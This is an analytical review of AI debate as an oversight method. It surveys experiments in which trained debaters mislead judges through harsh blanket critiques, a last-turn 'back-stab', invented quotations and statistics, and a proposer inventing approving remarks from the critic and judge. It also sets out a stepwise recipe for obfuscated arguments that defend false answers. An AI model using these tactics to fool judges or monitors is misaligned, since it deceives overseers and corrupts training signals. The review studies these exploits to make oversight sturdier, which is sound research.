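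Even the judges that appear to check may be relying on the critic. In the first pairing in the table, the judge's recall (the share of cases it catches) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accept the critic's verdict without checking it, although part of the gap arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. When the researchers replaced this judge with a model as strong as the debaters and had it judge the same transcripts, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after a lone advocate, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after a debate. If the judge's own checking had contributed much to its accuracy in debates, a better judge should have done noticeably better.

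In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems for three of the pairings, which brought the total to eight combinations of models and task, with gains in five. In one of the new gains, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 on mathematics after hearing a lone advocate and 0.746 after a debate. But it scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so the debate undid the damage from one-sided advocacy without giving the judge any useful information on balance. The small Qwen judge scored 0.625 on the bare solution, 0.625 with the critic's opening stance added, and 0.575 after the full debate. These differences are modest, and nobody has shown that tricks caused them, but they fit the pattern the game predicts, in which a judge becomes less accurate after hearing more argument.

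### Human and AI judges reading the same debaters

The comparison by Carro and colleagues suggests that people aren't always easier to mislead than AI judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten topics such as nuclear fusion and black hole imaging. One pair contrasted the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the false statement that it had funded exploratory research into such flights and then lost interest because they weren't viable. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate, so the researchers could see who had changed their minds and in which direction.

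Of the 507 people in the study, 92 read a debate and then judged the same pair of statements again on their own. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single advocate instead, and their accuracy fell from 51% to 49% while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

These debates seem closer to the cell of the game where both sides use evidence. The human judges knew little about the topics, so they could learn something new from even a short speech by the true side, and whatever tricks the untrained debater on the false side used did not obscure it.

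Most of the AI judges were more accurate than the people before reading a debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate barely changed the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed at about 91%, or GPT-4o, which went from 86% to 85%. All three small open models became less accurate. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about as large a loss as in the invented game, and ended up no more accurate than a coin flip.

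The debates that misled Gemma were about as even as designers can make them. The two copies wrote simultaneously under the same word limit, and the researchers presented every debate in both orders. These safeguards can't make a weak judge retain what it already knew. The experiment doesn't show whether particular tricks misled Gemma or it just couldn't follow the arguments. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate, but the human judges, who presumably faced the largest gap, were among those who benefited.

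The researchers also gave AI judges a starting belief by instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general view of a topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After a debate, judges with the true view went from 91% correct to 93%, and judges with the false view went from 13% to 8%. Neither change was statistically significant alone. Both became larger and significant when the final question was about a related statement that the debaters hadn't discussed. Judges with the true view then rose from 89% to 96%, and judges with the false view fell from 15% to 6%. The average over both groups barely moved in either version.

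This resembles the judge in the additive model who gives evidence too little weight, except that here the weight seems to depend on whether the evidence agrees with what the judge already thinks. It also means that the single percentage in each cell of the game could combine two kinds of judge, one that debate helps and one that it harms. The pattern isn't universal, since Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% with the false view. Judges also had instructions both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so some may have been following the first instruction without weighing the evidence.

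Adding judges recovers lost information only if they don't all lose the same information. If a trick works on one model, copies of that model will mostly make the same mistake, so a vote among them is unlikely to correct it. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, and discussing the debate didn't improve the copies' accuracy. Panels of seven with different models and assigned personas improved from 58% to 64% accuracy after discussion.

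### When the judge can check only a little

In one small experiment, judges did worse when they were given a way to check claims, though this should help if the problem is that they stop checking. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents, with one copy defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters could read a page-long description of the continent. The judge could not, but in some conditions it could ask another model, which had the description, whether the text supported a particular claim. The conditions differed in how many of these questions the judge could ask. All of them used the same debates, except that the 20-question condition used only 39. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

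| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as large as the debaters (70B) | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Smaller judge (8B) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not run |

The larger judge was nearly perfect without access to the facts, and letting it ask a single question about them made it wrong more than four times as often. In about 60% of the cases where this access turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and received the answer "no". The model answering the questions caused some of these errors. For example, the judge once asked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the model should have answered that the text did not address the claim. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors,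 it instead checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, was told it was true, and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

The first problem might disappear with a better source of answers. The second is harder to fix, because the judge checked a claim, got a correct answer, and still understood the question less well than before. In the two-by-two game, the judge's own check improves the true side's chances. A weak judge with only one or two questions may instead hurt the true side by giving more weight to whichever claim it happens to check. A debater who knew this could fill its speeches with statements that are true, easy to confirm and irrelevant, much like the dishonest debater in Kovařík and Carey's model, who only has to reveal irrelevant features. If the honest debater did the same, neither would have an advantage, but the judge would spend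 its few questions on facts that don't help it decide.

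## Exploits that help the false side more

If an exploit is stronger for the false side than for the true side, the two e terms in the additive model no longer cancel. Call the difference between them the gap, g = e_F − e_T. Then

P(true side wins) = σ(d − g),

and the true side is the favourite only while its advantage in evidence, d, is larger than the gap. With d = 1, a gap of 0.4 gives the true side a 65% chance of winning, and a gap of 1.5 gives it 38%.

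A gap larger than d also changes what the debaters learn. A trick that only hides evidence weakens the incentive to give true answers, but a gap of 1.5 with d = 1 reverses that incentive. A false answer then beats a true one 62% of the time and another false one half the time, so a model that chooses its own answers gets more reward by choosing false ones.

More skilful debaters may find both better evidence and better exploits, so more skill doesn't necessarily help the true side. Suppose training doubles d from 1 to 2. If the gap g rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the true side's chance of winning goes from 65% to 77%. If the gap rises to 2.5 instead, the chance falls to 38%. The debaters become more persuasive in both cases, and each copy still wins half its debates in self-play, so developers can't tell the two cases apart without some questions whose answers they know. In these terms, hoping that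 lies are harder to tell than to refute means hoping that d will stay larger than g.

### A judge who already believes the false answer

A judge who already believes a falsehood gives the side defending it a head start, which worried Irving and colleagues and is one source of a gap between the two sides. The true side can appeal to the judge's beliefs only where they are right. They may be right most of the time, so prejudice could even help the true side on balance over a large set of questions, but debate is most needed on the questions where the judge is wrong.

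Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of them. Two GPT-4o debaters argued over 121 factual claims in three-round debates, and judges could ask them questions. Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points.

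This is encouraging, but the sceptics had started out almost as accurate as the others (62.0% against 64.2%), so a person's general outlook was a poor guide to whether they were wrong about a particular claim. How sure the judges were of a wrong first answer is more informative. After a debate, 61.5% of those with low confidence in a wrong answer switched to the right one, compared with 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. The highest and lowest of these rates are about 1.2 apart in log-odds, which gives a rough idea of how much a firm false belief can add to the gap. (It is only rough, because people may be surest of wrong answers on claims where the truth is hard to defend.)

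Rahman and colleagues also had a lone GPT-4o advocate argue for an assigned answer, which was expected to be right half the time. When it argued for the truth to judges who had started out wrong, 75% of them changed their minds. When it argued for a falsehood to judges who had started out right, 51% did. Being right therefore seemed to help the advocate even with no opponent, but more judges had started out right, and overall accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among mainstream judges, accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after the lone advocate, but about half of that gap comes from the advocate making those judges less accurate. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points over their own first answers.

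A judge's prejudice can do more damage when debaters choose their own answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models which side of a moral or otherwise contested question they wanted to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own view, the models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but they rarely switched without a description. The researchers then assigned the opposite side to an opponent. In a debate where both copies of a model may choose, both could defend the judge's mistake, and the judge would never hear the case for the true answer. Defending the mistake together is an equilibrium when g is larger than d, because a debater who switched to the true answer would win less than half the time.

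### False stories that are simpler than the truth

A false answer sometimes has a short, intuitive explanation while the true one needs a careful distinction. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates at OpenAI in which people argued over tricky physics problems. In one problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over.

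The argument sounds fine because "the iceberg" can mean the ice and its air, or only the ice. The ice alone does end up displacing more water, but the ice and air together do not. The dishonest debater uses "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent challenges the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together when the opponent challenges the claim about spilling. The honest debater has to explain this to somebody who finds the physics confusing, and the rules allowed only 250 characters for an argument.

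The true side gains just as much from telling a simple story if the truth has a simple version. If the truth needs qualifications, a simple version has to leave some out, and the opponent can then attack a real mistake. Ambiguity is also worth less to the true side, because a sound argument works with one meaning throughout and a debater making it has little to gain from switching between two.

Barnes and colleagues chose questions with no simple, decisive argument for the right answer, so their debates can't show how common this kind of gap is. They also noticed that honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking the dishonest side's framing of the problem instead of presenting their own, so they had each side build its own case and attack the other's.

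The researchers added cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. A debater can question a copy of its opponent that was saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which step was attacked later, so it can't pick whichever meaning is convenient. The honest debater can then tell which step to challenge if the answers are consistent, or show the judge the contradiction if they aren't. This seemed promising in several practical examples, although the researchers could only approximate it because their debaters were people. It doesn't help against a false story that is simple and consistent.

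### Claims that are hard to check or slow to refute

A debater with the true answer can invent facts as easily as its opponent can, and a reward for winning doesn't discourage it. If the judge can't check either side's inventions and believes both equally, both debaters share the exploit. But an invented fact may help a debater more if it has no good genuine arguments. A judge who has already read two strong, genuine arguments may barely notice a third that is made up. If invention adds 1.2 to the false side and only 0.4 to the true side, the false side gains a net 0.8, and with d = 1 the true side wins 55% of the time.

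When the dispute is about a text, software can check quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only verified ones. This makes invented quotations much less useful, but it doesn't stop a debater from misreading a real one. Arnesen and colleagues reproduce a debate about why a family was travelling. One debater presented a character's plan to have lots of babies as proof that the family were missionaries, and the other presented a grandfather's boast about his fortune as proof that they were travelling to make money.

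Most claims can't be matched against a text. Kenton and colleagues warn that on value judgments and questions with no clear right answer, an AI judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible or flattering arguments. That would reduce d without necessarily reducing g.

Even a claim that the judge can check may take longer to refute than to make. Suppose each side has 150 words, the false side has no real evidence, and a full speech of evidence adds 1.5 to the true side's log-odds of winning, so the true side normally wins 82% of the time. The false side then uses 25 words on an invented statistic that adds 1 to its own log-odds if the true side doesn't answer it. A full refutation takes 75 words. If the true side ignores the statistic, it wins 62% of the time. If it refutes the statistic, it has room for only half its evidence and wins 68% of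 the time. The invented statistic therefore raises the false side's chance of winning from 18% to at least 32%, even if the judge no longer believes it.

The true side gains very little by copying this tactic, because it has to leave out good evidence to make room for a refutation. The false side has no good evidence to omit, so it can spend half its speech this way and lose nothing.

A penalty for proven lies can restore the balance. In this example, a penalty of 0.75 brings a true side that refutes the statistic back to 82%, and any larger penalty means the lie lowers the false side's chances. Barnes and colleagues went further and told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so a proven lie would lose the debate. They worried that this might be a poor rule for training, because it rewards complete honesty but may not reward a debater for becoming somewhat less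 dishonest. Early in training, partial improvement may be the only kind available.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The most troubling source of a gap is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that a long argument is wrong somewhere but neither knows where. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debates need long arguments because a computation that an AI system can check in a few steps may be far too long to write out in steps that a person can check. The debaters therefore explore only part of the argument. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can decide. This process relies on the honest debater knowing which claim to dispute.

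Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that people defending wrong answers could often make this impossible. Their recipe goes roughly as follows:

1. Take the answer you have to defend, and find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Make sure the subclaim has enough substance that assuming it would help your case even if it is false, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
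3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Do the same again for the claims you now have to defend.

After enough rounds, the debater has either reached something true or collected so many convenient false premises that a wrong answer is easy to support.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number. Computers can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to factor it. The honest debater says the number has prime factors and cites a primality test, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into the claims that no prime factor is below some number X and that none is above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because doing so reliably would amount to factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the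 dishonest debater can split the smaller range again.

They also give a version in formal logic, which shows how well the flaw can be hidden. Let F be a false statement, and let A, B and C be statements that each seem about 50% likely. The dishonest debater defends F by claiming A, and claiming that A implies F. It then defends the first claim using B and the second using C, which leaves four claims. Exactly one is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows.

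| If these are the facts | The one false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is true, C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | (B implies A) implies A |

Each further round doubles the number of claims, but only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, so an honest debater who guesses which half to dispute in each round will reach the false one in about one of every thousand debates.

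A judge who distrusted arguments like this would also distrust some honest ones, which can also be long and can also fail because of one bad step. Barnes and Christiano drew diagrams of two honest arguments about physics, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final small claims. The dishonest debater can also claim that a sound argument must have a mistake in it somewhere, just as the honest debater does with an unsound one.

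The true side gains almost nothing by copying the false side's deliberate obfuscation, because its ordinary long argument already survives every check. How the judge treats long arguments matters more. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody can point to a flaw, the false side can construct one for its answer, but if the judge rejects long arguments, the true side loses whenever its case requires one.

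An honest debater can sometimes get around this by persuading the judge that somebody would have found a flaw if one existed. That might work for RSA-2048, because checking a proof is much easier than factoring the number. In other cases, the honest debater's only reason may be a feel for the subject, built up over many similar problems, which a layperson can't check.

Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, which suggests the method is fairly general. But their debaters were human, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that a debate can be trusted only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it.

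### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a later protocol that uses robustness and no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her claim into q subclaims. An estimator, Bob, states how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one that a human can judge. Alice gains if Bob's number was wrong in the direction she named and loses if it was wrong in the other. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

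Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say this. Alice's conclusion is false because it needs all ten subclaims, but each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one at random, says that 90% is too low, and the human judges it immediately, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. A code reviewer is in a similar position when they can't find a bug but can say which parts are likely to contain one, and leave the programmer to supply tests.

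Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover in this game, even one whose argument is obfuscated, there is an estimator that uses only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's average winnings close to what her correct answers earn. They also prove that an honest prover can secure a positive expected reward against any estimator, but only if she can correctly answer every subclaim in her argument when asked and the argument is stable.

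An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. In their example, two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all hold is less stable. Its ρ is 10, because a 1% error rate in each step could overturn the conclusion 10% of the time.

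The stability condition protects the judge but can hurt the true side. An honest prover whose only argument is fragile will lose, because the protocol can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the right way to err because they think people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many uncertain judgments.

The guarantees could be hard to obtain. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 when q is 2 and about a billion when q is 10. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρᵐ⁺¹ when the argument goes m levels deep. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while rewards in the last round can be as large as 1. Noise in training might therefore hide the difference between right and wrong answers. These are worst-case bounds, and real debates may be easier.

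The results are theorems about an idealised game, and training would still have to reach its equilibrium. They also assume the human's answers in the last round are true, so they don't protect against exploits that work on that human. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability.

### Which side gains from persuasive skill

The clearest measurements of whether skill favours the true side date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Khan and colleagues had debaters argue for three rounds about stories of roughly 7,000 tokens that the judge could not read. They made 20 debaters of differing skill from four language models, using best-of-N sampling or having a model criticise and revise the speeches. They then ran a tournament and gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong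 one.

Debaters had higher Elo ratings when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, and the difference, which measures d − g, tended to be larger for more persuasive debaters. Arnesen and colleagues note that this trend is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4. With the strongest debaters, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for AI and human judges who saw only the question and the two possible answers. A score of 76% means that d − g was about 1.15 in log-odds, or 200 Elo points, but g could have been small, or large and outweighed by d.

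Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, instead of only selecting its speeches. On 433 test questions, its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67% over training, while judge accuracy rose by 4 points.

Those numbers suggest that most of what the model learned helped both sides. The final version beat the starting version 82.5% of the time, which corresponds to an average gain in persuasiveness of about 1.5 in log-odds. The gain of 4 percentage points in accuracy corresponds to only about 0.2 at the accuracy levels in this experiment. Training therefore added roughly 1.6 to the model's persuasiveness when it defended the right answer and 1.4 when it defended the wrong one, so nearly all of the gain cancelled and the small remainder favoured the right answer. The conversion is crude, partly because a win in the tournament depended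 on two debates.

Some signs suggest that this remainder came from evidence. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories, while models trained as lone advocates quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. An untrained GPT-4o judge also ranked versions of the debater almost exactly as the training judge did, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the lone advocates. The debaters had evidently learned more than the quirks of one judge, but both judges belonged to the GPT-4 family and may share some weaknesses.

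Both experiments hid the source text from the judge, which limits what they can show about g. A judge who can't read the story needs quotations from it, so a debater can win by supplying them, and the right answer usually has better ones. Persuading the judge and informing the judge are therefore more closely linked than they might be elsewhere. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage over a lone advocate shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Arnesen and colleagues themselves doubt that access to a text is a good stand-in for superior reasoning. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources to cite, so some of the improvement in their study may also have come from giving the judge facts.

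The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues tested whether models argue better for what they believe. It used no hidden text, and it couldn't measure accuracy because its questions had no right answers. The researchers asked each model 300 subjective questions five times, reworded them, and kept the 145 on which every model stayed consistent. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the position they had said they held.

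This apparent advantage for honest debaters may come from the judge's beliefs. The judge picked the same position in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing for it, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the judge's beliefs played a substantial part. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, which is plausible for models trained on similar data, the debaters would have won more often when defending those beliefs even if they argued no better for them.

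A second comparison had the opposite result. GPT-5 read pairs of arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. It generally judged that the arguments against the belief were clearer and more relevant and cited more evidence. A judge who scores speeches on qualities like these might therefore favour the debater who doesn't believe its own case. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people, but they say it is unclear how far the analogy holds.

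Any advantage from sincerity would help the true side only when the model's belief is correct. In self-play, both debaters are copies of the same model and share its beliefs, so when the model is mistaken, the copy defending the true answer argues for something it doesn't believe. The advantage then goes to the false side and adds to g.

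## Exploits that belong to the critic's turn

The proposer–critic format gives the debaters different jobs, so the critic has exploits that the proposer can't copy. The critic reads the proposal before writing, gains whenever the judge rejects the proposal, and in some versions of the format speaks last.

The critic reads the proposal first, so it can fit its attack to it. Suppose there are 20 stock objections, and each would independently fool the judge on 5% of correct solutions. A critic that picks an objection at random gets 5% of correct solutions rejected, while one that can tell which objection will work on which solution gets about 64% rejected (1 − 0.95²⁰). The proposer can't adapt in this way because it must commit to a solution before it knows which objection the critic will use.

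The critic gains from any rejection, so a trick that makes rejection more likely lowers judge accuracy when the proposal is right and raises it when the proposal is wrong. The trick therefore does more damage as the proposer improves. If it adds 30 percentage points to the rejection rate for right and wrong proposals alike, judge accuracy rises by 12 points when the proposer is right 30% of the time, but falls by 24 points when the proposer is right 90% of the time.

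Speaking last lets the critic save its worst false claims for a turn that the proposer can't answer.

### Harsh critiques in competition mathematics

Wells and colleagues saw a critic use these advantages when they trained debaters on the two hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They then repeated the runs with the debaters' starting model as the judge.

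The experiments used two debate formats. In the shorter one, the proposer writes a solution, the critic replies and the judge decides. In the longer one, the proposer answers the critique and the critic responds once more before the judge decides. The critic has the last turn in both. Each turn could be up to 768 tokens long, or about 500 to 600 words.

For comparison, they trained the proposer alone, once as the single-player baseline, which they expected to do worst, and once with a reward for matching the known answer, which they expected to do best. With the small judge, proposal accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run, and both debate formats finished between the two comparisons, as predicted. With the stronger judge, accuracy again rose in every run, but the four runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could already separate right from wrong proposals almost perfectly when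 training began, so a critic had little to add.

Meanwhile, in the longer format, the small judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The stronger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof. This objection applies to almost any solution to a problem that asks only for an answer, so it suits a critic trained to win every time. In the longer format, the critic also learned what Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. It said in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then declared it incorrect in its final turn.

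Wells and colleagues blame the protocol, in which the critic always gains from persuading the judge that the proposal is wrong, gets no reward for honesty, and moves last. They expect similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks. The back-stab supports their point about moving last, since the trick would fail if the proposer could reply. How much each advantage contributes to the ordinary harsh critiques is less clear, because the critic had all three in both formats.

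The plots come from a single random seed, though Wells and colleagues say their other experiments were consistent with them. They also worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline's, and lacked the controls to show that each part of the debate setup helps. The evidence that debate beats the single-player baseline is therefore weak. The evidence that the critic exploits the judge is somewhat better, because the exploitation appeared with both judges and went against the positive result the researchers were hoping for.

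### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues got a more favourable result with a larger model and a harder task. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They held out half the problems for validation, and the judge model was right about 67% of the time when it tried to solve these itself. The trained model, which played both proposer and critic, started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

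The proposer earned r and the critic 1 − r. The critic could reason privately, but the researchers limited its visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the proposer for matching them.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | 72.6% |
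| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and training on true answers, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. In the baseline, accuracy fell and the judge's MCC declined steadily. In debate, accuracy levelled off and the MCC remained stable for much longer. This difference matters because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop training.

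One of their baseline transcripts shows what a critic might have prevented. During the day, a boss puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed before lunch. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. The proposer answered 2⁷, or 128, one for each set of letters from 1 to 7 that could still be in the pile, with letter 9 always typed first. It then added made-up comments from the critic and the judge approving the solution, and the real judge accepted it.

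The correct answer is 704. Letter 9 may also have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain untyped, there are k + 2 possibilities instead of one. A critic could have pointed this out in a sentence. Without a critic, the judge's checking also became more superficial over training, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

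Two debate transcripts show the judge handling critiques well. In one, the proposer minimised an expression by using a boundary value that can't actually occur. The critic explained this within its 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In the other, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge worked through that too and rejected the accusation. (The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how often either outcome occurred.)

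The 2-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks, partly because the 77.3% comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident. It treats several answers to the same problem as independent, when such answers tend to be right or wrong together because some problems are harder than others. They also pooled three baseline runs that differed only in random seed, and four debate runs that differed in word limit or prompt, though they say the debate runs looked similar to one another and varied about as much as the baseline runs.

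They also used the same validation results to pick each run's peak and to measure its height, which probably inflates every figure in the table. It may inflate debate's figure most, because a long plateau offers more chances for a lucky high point than a curve that rises and falls.

The baseline's long decline is unlikely to be luck, but differences in training speed may explain part of the contrast with debate. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in debate for stability, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The debate proposer had therefore learned less than the baseline proposer by any given step, and may have needed more steps to discover an exploit. Slowing the baseline's training to match would show how much of debate's stability comes from the critic.

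### Limiting the critic's words

The good result depended on keeping critiques short. In the preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic came to dominate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them.

A limit on the critic alone offsets its advantage without removing it. With a limit of 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Designers have to find the right limit by trial and error, and it may change with the judge and the task. A critic that wins slightly too often is harder to notice than one that wins nearly every debate, because its win rate could simply reflect how often the proposals are wrong.

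The limit that holds back false critiques also restricts honest ones. If the error is in a subtle condition on a theorem, the critic may need to state the theorem, explain the condition and show why the problem violates it before the judge can see that the answer is wrong. A short critique may have to leave one of these out. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues worry that the judge could then miss subtle flaws in the proposer's solutions.

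Instructions did not restrain the critic. The default prompt called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by late in training. A different prompt, which told the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct, led to the same behaviour. The reward of 1 − r favours an attack under both prompts, and training pushed the critic towards attacking.

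Another option is to change the critic's reward. Allowing draws would let a critic concede without losing outright, but preliminary runs with draws did no better than the single-player baseline, and neither did runs with a fixed critic. The researchers also froze the proposer and rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly. It did learn to classify solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for that directly, so the hard part seems to be convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the critic's arguments may too rarely change them. Rewarding correct verdicts also requires the true answers, so it couldn't replace debate on tasks where nobody has them.

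### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Giving the proposer the last word removes one of the critic's advantages. Kenton and colleagues tested this with the same judge model, weakened by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its visible response under 50 words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem on its own and had to rely on the debaters.

Against this judge, the critic bluffed most of the time. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid critiques were nearly all about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, and its MCC was much less stable than the standard judge's, though still more stable than in training without a critic.

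Adding a rebuttal improved the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy. The proposer became nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In one transcript, the critic named no error but urged the judge to look closely at the proposer's calculus. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge rightly accepted the solution.

The rebuttal might have helped by exposing the critic's bluffs, or by giving the proposer a turn for its own exploits, which could partly cancel the critic's. The proposer did use emphatic formatting and accusations, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal showed no benefit, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge already performing well.

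In the longer format that Wells and colleagues used, the proposer also had a rebuttal, but the critic spoke after it and learned to save its attack until then. A rebuttal may therefore help mainly when it comes last. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made little difference in untrained debates, but warned against concluding that rebuttals have no value during training. The results with the weakened judge suggest that the warning was right.

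### Why proposals can improve while the judge rejects them

Wells and colleagues trained a proposer that kept getting more accurate even as the judge rejected more of its correct answers. The explanation below fits this result, but neither they nor Kenton and colleagues tested it.

Many training algorithms score an answer by comparing it with other answers to the same question. Wells and colleagues had their model debate each question eight times and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its eight rewards. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. They did the same calculation separately for the critic's rewards. If the critic lowers the reward of every proposal by the same amount, the subtraction removes the effect completely.

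A critic will usually lower some rewards more than others. In this invented example, four of the eight answers are right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Group average | Right answers' lead over the average | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns its exploit | 90% | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 70% |
| After | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 60% |
| If the critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 50% |

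In the middle row, the judge rejects most correct answers. Training still favours them because they earn more than wrong ones, but their lead over the average reward is half as large. In the last row, every answer earns the same reward, so the proposer has nothing to learn from.

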